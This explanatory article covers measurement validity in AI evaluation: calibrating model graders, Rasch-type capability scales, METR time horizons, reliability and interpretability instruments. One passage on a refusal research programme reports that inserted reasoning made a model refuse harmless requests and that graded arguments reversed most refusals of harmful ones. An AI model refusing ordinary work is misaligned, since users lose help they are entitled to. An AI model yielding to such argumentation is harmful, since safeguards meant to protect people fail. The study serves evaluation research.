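# Measurement validity criteria in science and how they apply to AI evaluation

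## What a measurement claims, and the six requirements

Measurement validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support what people conclude from a measurement. An exam mark supports a conclusion about a pupil's ability in history if the exam covers history, two markers would give roughly the same mark, and the mark does not depend mainly on something else, such as handwriting speed. Most of what scientists now require of a measurement comes from metrology (the science of physical measurement and its units), psychometrics (the theory of psychological and educational tests), and the study of experimental design.

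Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) make two kinds of measurement. They test what a model does by giving it tasks and scoring its answers, and they measure what happens inside the model while it works, a field called interpretability. In both cases the result is a number, and researchers usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it.

### One score, two claims

Suppose a language model correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school pupils, for a score of 75%. One might conclude that the model can solve similar problems, or that it reasons well. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of validity on a similar contrast, between the modest claim that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook and the ambitious claim that it has reached the mathematical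 reasoning of a human expert.

The claim about similar problems needs fairly little support. The twenty problems have to be a fair sample of their kind, and the model has to attempt later problems under much the same conditions. The textbook claim needs a bit more, but a researcher can check it without a theory of reasoning by giving both tests to many models and seeing whether the olympiad score predicts the textbook score.

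"It reasons well" is a broader claim, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). Olympiad answers give little information about any of these. To defend the broader claim, a researcher would want to show that the score correlates with other measures of reasoning, that it does not simply reflect memorisation or verbal fluency, and that the parts of the test relate to each other as the parts of reasoning should. Salaudeen and colleagues give the general rule that the wider the gap between what someone measured and what the claim is about, the stronger the evidence has to be.

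Psychologists call mathematical reasoning a *construct*, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from indicators, such as answers to problems. Accuracy on the questions in one particular textbook is a *criterion*, which a person can measure directly by counting correct answers.

A score that fails to support a broad claim can still support a narrow one. The olympiad score may be poor evidence of expert reasoning but good evidence of performance on the next set of olympiad problems. The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that one does not validate a test, only "a principle for making inferences". On their view, which some theorists reject, nobody can say whether a benchmark is valid until someone specifies the claim it is meant to support.

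Inferring the broad claim from the narrow one is common enough that Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers based on the same work, uses the olympiad case to warn against it. This inference can also have legal consequences, because Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers of models in the higher-risk class have more obligations.

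### From a concept to a number

Researchers make several decisions to get from the word "reasoning" to the figure of 75%. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, sort these decisions into four levels, which they adapt from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Borrowing from social science makes sense because social scientists have spent over fifty years measuring concepts like democracy and ideology, which are as abstract and disputed as reasoning.

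The *background concept* is at the top and includes everything that people understand by a term. For mathematical reasoning, it is broad and inconsistent, because educators disagree about what mathematical reasoning is, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about reasoning in general.

The next level down is the *systematised concept*, an explicit definition that connects the term to things a person can observe and lists the indicators to record. One researcher might record correct final answers, while another might record whether each step in the working is correct, or count redundant steps.

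The third level is the *measurement instrument*, which is whatever turns observations into a score. Here it consists of the twenty problems, the answer key, the rule for partly correct answers and the formula for the average. The fourth level is the *measurements*, and the example has one, 75%.

Researchers move down these levels when they design a test and back up when they make a claim from its results. The claim "it solves similar problems" stays close to the bottom level, but "it reasons well" is a claim about the background concept at the top. To support that second claim, researchers have to defend the choices made at every level along the way.

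Keeping the levels separate helps locate faults. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring how much of a model's output demeans social groups. Their definition lists linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Annotators count each pattern in each output, and the counts are added into a total. If the list leaves out common slurs, the definition is at fault, and more careful counting will not fix it. A bug that drops one pattern from the sum is a fault in the instrument, even if the list is good. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell whether there is a fault or which kind it is.

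One criticism of machine learning is that researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, start from broad definitions of a stereotype and leave the rest to paid annotators, who may well disagree about whether a true generalisation counts. Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities" and FrontierMath from the contribution AI might make to mathematical research, so two scores both labelled mathematical reasoning may measure rather different things.

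### Instruments for what a model does

Researchers compare models using a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. GPQA, for example, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A program can easily score it by comparing the model's choices with the answer key.

Essays, advice and long chains of reasoning have no answer key, so they need a judge. Increasingly, the judge is a *model grader*, a second language model that reads the answer along with marking instructions and returns a mark. The grader is then part of the instrument, and its faults affect the score. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) treats one such grader as something that itself needs validating. The paper starts from an old lesson in psychometrics, that a well-founded construct does not by itself produce a working instrument.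 Its grader returns six component judgements, excerpts of evidence, its reasoning and a confidence score for each of nine dimensions of cognition.

### Instruments for what happens inside it

A language model processes text by passing long lists of numbers, called *activations*, through a stack of layers. Interpretability researchers want to know what information the activations carry and which parts of the model produce a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods, a handful of which come up often.

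A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations from many texts for which the property is already known, trains the classifier on some of them, and tests it on the rest. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), typical properties are the language of a text or a person's profession. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but a probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

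Reading the network's individual units, its neurons, without a probe mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to address this problem. It learns to closely reproduce each activation as a combination of a few entries, or *features*, from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that in one common design, between 32 and 150 features are active at a time. Training does not name the features, so researchers or another model infer what each one stands for from the texts that activate it most strongly, and the resulting label is a claim that may be wrong.

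Ablation and patching go further, because they interfere with the model. In *ablation*, the researcher removes a component's activation, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, and sees what changes in the output. In *patching*, the researcher replaces the activation with one from another run. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copy one component's activation from the Italian run into the French run. If the model's answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component probably carries information about the country. The result is also a number, which is how much the patch changes some measure of the output, such as the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome".

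A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example is continuing a repeated sequence, where a model given A B C A B should predict C. In a small two-layer model, researchers traced this behaviour to two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. One head marks each position with the token (roughly, the word) just before it. The other uses those marks to find the position after the earlier B and retrieves the C.

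A researcher can test a circuit by ablating it, which should make the behaviour fail, or by replacing everything outside it with activations from an unrelated run, which should leave the behaviour intact. Real circuits rarely pass both tests while staying small. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

All of these are instruments in the same sense as the olympiad problems. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) points out that a claim like "This head writes the refusal direction" rests on the result of a geometric comparison, an ablation or a patch, even though it sounds like a plain description of a model.

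### Repeatable and still wrong

A bathroom scale shows three kilograms when nothing is on it. A person who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it five times and reads 73 each time, so the readings are consistent but wrong. Averaging more readings would not help, because the error is systematic. It always goes in the same direction, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. Putting a known weight on the scale would reveal the error. Resetting the zero would correct the readings, but they still would not measure fitness, even if the owner interpreted them that way.

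Benchmarks can go wrong in the same way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark may reproduce the same score while systematically leaving part of the construct untested. Interpretability has cases closer to the slipped zero. Reblitz-Richardson found that a method for estimating how much a single attention head contributes to the model's running state overestimated that contribution about threefold in one model family, because it skipped a rescaling step specific to that family. The method ran without crashing and returned a plausible number, which could easily be mistaken for a finding.

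A scale can be checked against reference masses, but researchers have no known quantity of reasoning to check a benchmark against. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks from rulers and scales because abstract constructs have no definite metric. Researchers therefore have to rely on several indirect checks, each of which catches a different error.

### The six requirements

Six such checks recur across metrology, psychometrics and experimental design. The table applies each to the olympiad score.

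| Requirement | Definition | Question about the 75% | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Establishing what an instrument's readings mean by comparing them with cases whose value is known | What does 75% amount to, given how models or people of known ability score? | Trusting a reading from an instrument that is off, or that cannot detect the attribute at all |
| Reliability | The share of the variation in scores that is due to real differences and not to measurement error | Would models keep their places on a second run, or on twenty other problems of the same kind? | Taking noise for a difference |
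| Baseline separation | Showing that the score exceeds what the same procedure gives when the attribute is absent or when a trivial method takes the test | What would guessing score? | Crediting the model with a result that needs no ability |
| Confound control | Ruling out other factors that could produce the same result | Did the model see these problems, with their answers, in training? | Naming the wrong cause |
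| Generalisation | Showing that the result holds for tasks, models, settings or outcomes beyond those tested | Does the model do as well on new problems, in other formats? | Stretching a local result |
| Discriminant validity | Showing that measures of different constructs come apart | Does the score follow reasoning in particular, or just the general strength of the model? | Giving one attribute the name of another |

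Calibration comes from metrology, where a laboratory compares its instrument with a reference standard. AI researchers mostly lack reference standards, so they use a *positive control* instead, which is a case where the attribute is known to be present. If an instrument fails to detect the attribute in that case, its negative results in other cases give no information.

Reliability and discriminant validity come from test psychology. Reliability belongs to classical test theory, which treats every observed score as a true score plus an error. Discriminant validity goes back to a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who paired it with *convergent validity*, the requirement that measures of the same construct agree with one another. Agreement alone is weak evidence in AI because strong models tend to do well at everything. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) observes that any two benchmarks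 will therefore correlate unless the analyst accounts for general strength. Two "reasoning" benchmarks may agree only because both reflect that general strength.

The other three belong to experimental design, although psychologists use them too. A control group is a baseline, and people are assigned to groups at random to break the link between the treatment and every confound. Campbell, with Julian Stanley, also gave one of the first systematic accounts of *external validity*, the experimenter's term for generalisation. *Internal validity* concerns causes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) phrases the internal question as "Did AI access cause the difference?" and strictly separates it from the question of what the difference consists in. For example, a trial could show that an AI assistant caused programmers to write more lines of code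 without showing whether the code was better.

The six requirements overlap. A baseline is, in a way, a calibration at the zero point. If a model memorised the olympiad answers, the memorisation confounds its score and is also why the score will not carry over to new problems.

### Other lists

There is no canonical list of validity types, and the published lists differ in length and wording. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses three types: content (whether the test covers the whole construct), criterion and construct. Salaudeen and colleagues use five, adding external validity and *consequential validity*, which concerns the effects of using the score. The psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished six aspects of validity, which the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adopts. Wallach and colleagues offer seven "lenses", beginning with *face validity*,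 or whether the measurement looks reasonable.

Lists of requirements for interpretability include some familiar criteria under new names. Barez and colleagues propose attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. "Stability" across random seeds and paraphrases is close to reliability. Part of "causal validity" tests whether interfering with a component affects the target behaviour more than other behaviours, which serves much the same purpose as discriminant validity.

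Terms that different frameworks share are more likely to mislead than new ones, because their meanings can differ. Messick uses "external" to mean that a score predicts outside criteria. Salaudeen and colleagues use "external validity" to mean that a result generalises, which Messick listed separately. They also place structural validity, roughly whether the make-up of the score matches the make-up of the construct, under construct validity, while Wallach and colleagues place it under content validity.

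The six requirements do not cover the consequences of using a score. They also do not list content validity separately, so the problem of a test missing parts of the construct comes up mainly under generalisation. Salaudeen and colleagues doubt that any single checklist could resolve every issue of validity. They point to intelligence tests, which have existed for more than a century and whose validity psychologists are still trying to improve.

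## Calibration: what a score means on a known scale

A bathroom scale that reads 73 kilograms for a 70-kilogram person is still useful to anyone who knows how its readings relate to known masses. Calibration is the process of finding that relation. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012) describes two steps. The laboratory first measures standards of known value and records the instrument's readings, along with the uncertainties of both the standards and the readings. It then uses that record to determine how to convert later readings into results.

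Suppose the laboratory puts masses of 20, 50 and 80 kilograms on the scale and reads 23, 53 and 83. The first step gives the relation "reading = mass + 3". The second step inverts it, so a reading of 73 means 70 kilograms. If the readings had been 22, 55 and 88, the correction would be to divide by 1.1. The scale does not have to change. According to the vocabulary, calibration should not be confused with adjustment, which is resetting the instrument, and people often mistake the first step for the whole of calibration. A leaderboard that lists familiar models next to a new one stops at about the first step, because it gives readings for known cases but no rule for interpreting a new reading.

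The corrected 70 needs a stated uncertainty, partly because the reference masses are not exact. The laboratory compared them with more accurate masses, which had been compared with a national standard. A result has *metrological traceability* if a documented, unbroken chain of such comparisons connects it to a reference. Each link adds uncertainty, and according to the vocabulary, even a complete chain does not rule out mistakes.

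Some uncertainty comes from the definition of the quantity. The length of a steel rod depends on its temperature, so a definition has to specify one, such as 20 °C. Whatever the definition leaves unspecified sets a lower limit on the uncertainty of every measurement, however good the instrument. The term "mathematical reasoning" leaves far more unspecified than "the length of a rod" does.

### The first thermometer

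The first instrument in a chain of calibrations has nothing to be compared with. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how physicists dealt with this in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them into equal parts. This works only if the liquid expands evenly. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads about 44. To find out which liquid expands evenly, physicists needed to know the true temperature, which they couldn't measure without a thermometer they already trusted.

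In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature, by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. This gave physicists a reason to prefer air, though it did not prove that air expands evenly. Thermodynamics later supplied a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and physicists used it to correct the air thermometers that had helped them reach that definition. Chang calls this gradual process epistemic iteration.

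The philosopher Eran Tal argues in *Calibration: Modelling the Measurement Process* (2017) that calibration depends on theory. Metrologists model the instrument and its surroundings and derive the correction and its uncertainty from that model. If the model's assumptions are wrong, the stated uncertainty may be wrong too.

AI researchers who measure reasoning are closer to Regnault's position than to a modern laboratory's. For narrower questions, though, they sometimes have known cases to calibrate against. The clearest example is a model grader whose marks people can check.

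### Correcting a grader with known error rates

Imagine that a model grader reads 1,000 answers and flags 120 of them, or 12%, as harmful. People label a separate sample of answers, and the researchers compare the grader's flags with those labels. The grader flags 90% of the harmful answers, which is its *sensitivity*, and passes 95% of the harmless ones, which is its *specificity*. The flags therefore come from two sources:

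observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, the share of answers that are harmful is 0.07 divided by 0.85, or 8.2%. Counting is one way to check this. If 82 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the grader flags about 74 of them and about 46 of the 918 harmless answers, for a total of 120. More than a third of the flags are false alarms, even though the grader is right at least 90% of the time on both kinds of answer.

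Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders and adds a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula from the same equation for the observed rate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) says researchers commonly report raw grader marks without correction or confidence intervals.

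One weakness of the correction is that it can produce a negative rate when the grader flags very few answers. A grader with a specificity of 0.95 flags 5% of answers even if none are harmful, so an observed rate of 3% gives a corrected rate below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced this problem when it used a classifier to find similar pairs among reviews of scientific papers. The classifier correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. Whenever it marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the researchers set the corrected rate to zero. That threshold is based on three mistakes among 94 pairs, and two more mistakes would have raised it to 5.3%. The researchers accounted for this uncertainty by resampling the error rates as well as the papers when they computed their intervals.

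*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from agents that handled transactions for real users. In one batch, the grader flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the observed rate is zero, the formula returns zero or less, so the grader's output could not put any limit on the true rate. The study also notes that its sensitivity of about 0.2 was calculated over patterns of defects, while the flagged share was calculated over single conversation turns. A correction needs both figures for the same unit.

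A second weakness is the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the observed rate. At J = 0.85 an error of one percentage point grows to 1.2 points, and at J = 0.15 it grows to 6.7.

The most serious problem arises when researchers measure the grader's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another model. This saves human labelling, but it assumes that the grader judges both models' answers equally well. Fiedler tested the assumption on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Because the questions have known answers, Fiedler could calculate the true difference in accuracy, which was 4.8 percentage points in Gemma's favour. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09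 for Gemma's. The estimates of Gemma's lead were as follows.

| Method | Estimated lead (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw marks put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error while giving an interval that excluded the true value. Separate error rates removed this false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ starts from the average human label for a model and shifts it according to how the grader's marks on the unlabelled answers differ from its marks on the labelled ones. When the grader is poor, the shift gets little weight and the estimate depends mostly on the human labels. Here PPI++ put the right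 model ahead but overstated its lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a corrected comparison. These diagnostics can warn of a problem, but acceptable values don't guarantee that the comparison is correct. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, both diagnostics looked acceptable, yet the shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with high confidence.

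Even a good correction only aligns the grader with the reference standard, which is the human labels on the sample. If the annotators systematically miss some kind of harm, the corrected rate will leave it out too. Whether the grader gives the same answer the same mark each time is a matter of reliability rather than calibration.

### One scale for models and tests

Correcting a grader gives a more accurate percentage, but a percentage on one test cannot be compared directly with a percentage on another. A score of 75% on easy problems may take less ability than 40% on hard ones. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model in 1960 that places test-takers and test items on the same scale:

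probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher and to 88% when it is two units higher. A model one unit above another has odds of success 2.7 times as high on every item, easy or hard. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models took both. The constant odds ratio is also a strong assumption, because if one model is better at algebra and the other at geometry, no single ability figure fits both.

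The Rasch model also explains why very easy and very hard tests measure poorly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on test design, gives the information an item provides about ability as P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 99%, so about 25 items with a P of 99% provide as much information as one with a P of 50%. When almost everyone gets everything right, real differences in ability hardly change the score. Psychologists call this a *ceiling effect*, and the same problem at the bottom of a test is a *floor effect*. If a model solved all 20 olympiad problems, the Rasch model could put a lower limit on its ability but no upper limit.

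Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a related model to join up tests that cover different ranges. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible pairs, and fitted this curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (capability − difficulty))

It is not strictly a Rasch model, because each benchmark gets its own slope, which reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies. Curves with different slopes cross, so which of two benchmarks is harder can depend on the model taking them. The data are also average scores on whole benchmarks, because results for single questions are often unavailable. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its influence without adding any new data.

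The fit does not determine the zero or unit of the capability scale, so both must be chosen, much as the Celsius scale needs two fixed points. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, for which the fitted curve predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. The researchers acknowledge that a number like 2.65 means little by itself, and suggest expressing differences as multiples of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The smaller model o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half that gap above GPT-4.

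Such comparisons assume that a unit represents the same amount at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The metrology vocabulary distinguishes quantities with true units from *ordinal quantities*, such as Rockwell hardness, which can be ranked but whose differences have no physical meaning. The capability score gets its equal units from the assumed shape of the curve. The paper found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, but stretching the lower part of the scale could make this acceleration disappear without changing the order of any two models. A scale with a different unit also showed progress speeding up in 2024, which gives the finding some outside support.

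Ceiling and floor effects remain where the data are thin. Most scores on the newest benchmarks are low and lie on the flat part of the curve, so Ho and colleagues suspect that they have overestimated how difficult these benchmarks are. A single capability figure also does not show specialisation. Claude models did better than the curve predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

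### Human time as a unit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with a different unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with a probability of 50%. METR does not count the time the model itself takes, which may be much longer or shorter.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the method and reanalyse the data. The suite they studied had 228 software tasks. For most tasks, several software engineers attempted each one, typically about four times in total, and METR took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Each AI model then made several attempts at every task. METR's original method fits the following curve for each model:

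log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The odds of success are even when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power a/b. In an invented example where a is 3.6 and b is 0.6, with time in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes. The model succeeds on 77% of 16-minute tasks and 23% of 256-minute tasks. The equation closely resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

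This substitution gives the scale its meaning, but it also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relation from the data and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 3. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed in a similar way, with equal steps on one scale being unequal on the other.

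The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successful attempts, or no usable ones, and relied on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected if an error multiplies all task times by the same factor, because every horizon then shifts together. An error that grew with task length could make the doubling time wrong as well. This could happen if METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which the analysis could not test.

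By early 2026 the suite had a ceiling problem. METR (2026) had doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Analysis choices also began to matter more. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said that fixing one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

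METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), extends the scale with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its title also includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks of about one human work week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. A one-week horizon therefore describes tasks like those in the suite, where a program can mostly check the result, and does not mean that the model can do any job that takes a person a week.

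Ho and colleagues compared the two scales on the models that appeared on both. Their capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. As with Regnault's thermometers, this agreement gives some reason to trust both scales, but they could still share an error because both rely heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

### Positive controls inside the model

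Interpretability researchers usually lack even a rough unit like human time, but they can still test whether an instrument detects something they know is there. Reblitz-Richardson, who found the threefold error in attributing contributions to attention heads, collected six such failures in the same study, all from one research programme on how models refuse harmful requests.

One question was whether refusal draws on the same internal representation as moral judgement. Researchers can treat each activation as a point in a high-dimensional space. The difference between the average activations for refusals and for compliant answers gives a *direction* for refusal. Three directions from texts about morality span a small moral subspace. The instrument measures how much of the refusal direction lies within that subspace, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a low value seems to show that refusal has little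 to do with morality.

To check the instrument, Reblitz-Richardson measured a positive control, a set of moral directions that ought to fit. In the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the last position before the answer, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The 95th percentile was 0.557 for the *null*, a set of random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations. Known moral directions therefore scored below a level that 5% of random directions exceed, so a low score for refusal at that position would be uninformative.

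This happened because activations at this position vary in very few dimensions. The *participation ratio* estimates how many by squaring the sum of the variances along each axis and dividing by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of dimensions if the variance is spread evenly and approaches 1 if a single dimension dominates. Here it was 14.7, compared with at least 40 at positions inside the text. A random direction in a space of 14.7 dimensions typically has about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of its length in any three-dimensional subspace. The moral directions scored about the same.

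A low participation ratio does not always mean that the instrument fails. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same position was also narrow, but the moral directions scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48. The participation ratio is useful for choosing which positions to check, but deciding whether the instrument fails there requires a comparison with the positive control.

The null can also fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension held 59% of all the variance in the activations. Random directions drawn to match this pattern nearly all pointed the same way, and the 95th percentile of the null rose to 0.92. Almost nothing could score higher, so the test could not distinguish a moral direction from any other. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 and mostly solved the problem. In one case, however, refusal scored above the controls after rescaling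 but below them after removing the dominant dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that neither repair could be trusted there and that the measurement needed a different position or format.

The threefold overshoot involved a quantity with a known total. The contributions of a model's components should add up to the activation they jointly produce, so their sum divided by the actual activation should be 1. In OLMo-3 this ratio was 3.05. The programme's check only required a ratio of at least 0.90, so 3.05 passed. Including the skipped rescaling step brought the ratio to 0.9999. The check now also rejects anything above 1.10.

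Two other failures were ceiling effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching in activations from a related request changed the model's tendency to refuse, but the direction of the change varied erratically from case to case. The patch itself worked, since it shifted the model's moral judgements consistently. But the model was already refusing 83 to 100% of the requests, so refusal had little or no room to rise.

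With GPT-OSS-20B, the programme inserted reasoning that made requests look worse, which led the model to refuse harmless ones. It also inserted reasoning that made requests look more innocent, but this reversed none of seven refusals. These results suggested that inserted reasoning could cause refusals but never reverse them. The calculated interval had zero width because all seven cases came out the same, not because the estimate was precise. No reversals in seven attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43%. The seven requests were also ones the model refused every time. When the programme tried a graded series of stronger arguments, it reversed 6 of 10 refusals.

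The remaining failures came from measuring in the wrong place. For example, a large difference between Llama and OLMo shrank from 1.03 to 0.26 when measured at an earlier layer, before Llama's answer was fixed.

The evidence comes from only one research programme and four open-weight models, and Reblitz-Richardson showed each failure on only one or two of them. The collection contains only errors that somebody caught, so it cannot show how many the checks miss. They missed at least one, in the programme's own earlier paper, which had reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. After correction for the size of the activations, the ratio was about 2. The mistake was found in a fresh reading after publication.

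### The denominator of a rate

A percentage also needs a reference, because its meaning depends on what the researcher divides by. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for its test of factual knowledge, for example in its November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The firm divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions when it could have said that it did not know. A reader could easily misread it as the share of all the model's answers that were false.

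Two hypothetical models show how much this matters. The first answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, so it is wrong on 0.59 × 20%, or 11.8%, of all questions. The second answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on 30% of the rest, so it is wrong on 0.30 × 60%, or 18%. The second model's hallucination rate is about half the first's (30% versus 59%), but it gives more wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempts, the first gets 13% wrong and the second 31%.

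The firm's rate is a reasonable measure of how a model behaves when it does not know something. The share of attempted answers that are wrong is more useful to someone deciding how far to trust an answer.

### Calibration of stated confidence

In machine learning, "calibration" often means how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 80 are correct, its confidence is well calibrated. This is a property of the model being tested, whereas calibration in metrology concerns the instrument used to test it.

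A *reliability diagram* shows how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers group answers by stated confidence and plot the share of correct answers in each group. The points lie on the diagonal for a well-calibrated model and below it for an overconfident one. The name can be confusing because "reliability" here does not mean low measurement error.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

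A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. Suppose two models both answer 60% of questions correctly. The first assigns 60% confidence to every answer. The second assigns 90% to half of its answers and 30% to the rest, and those answers are correct 90% and 30% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.15 (lower is better), because only the second model's confidence separates the answers more likely to be correct from the rest.

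Checking confidence in this way also requires an instrument, such as a grader, that may itself need calibration in the metrological sense. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and one in five wrong answers. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence will appear to be right 68% of the time. The reliability diagram will then show the model as underconfident because of the grader's error.

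## Reliability: how much of a score is noise

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models rather than from errors that change from one measurement to the next. For example, a model might score 71% on a benchmark today, 69% tomorrow, and 67% on a different set of questions of the same kind. Errors that always go in the same direction are a separate problem, which can be fixed by resetting the scale or correcting the grader's bias.

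### True score and error

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed over the first two-thirds of the twentieth century, starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the test under equivalent conditions. It includes any systematic error, so a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high can be perfectly reliable.

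The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and are unrelated to true scores. Under those assumptions the variances add up, which gives the definition of reliability:

variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

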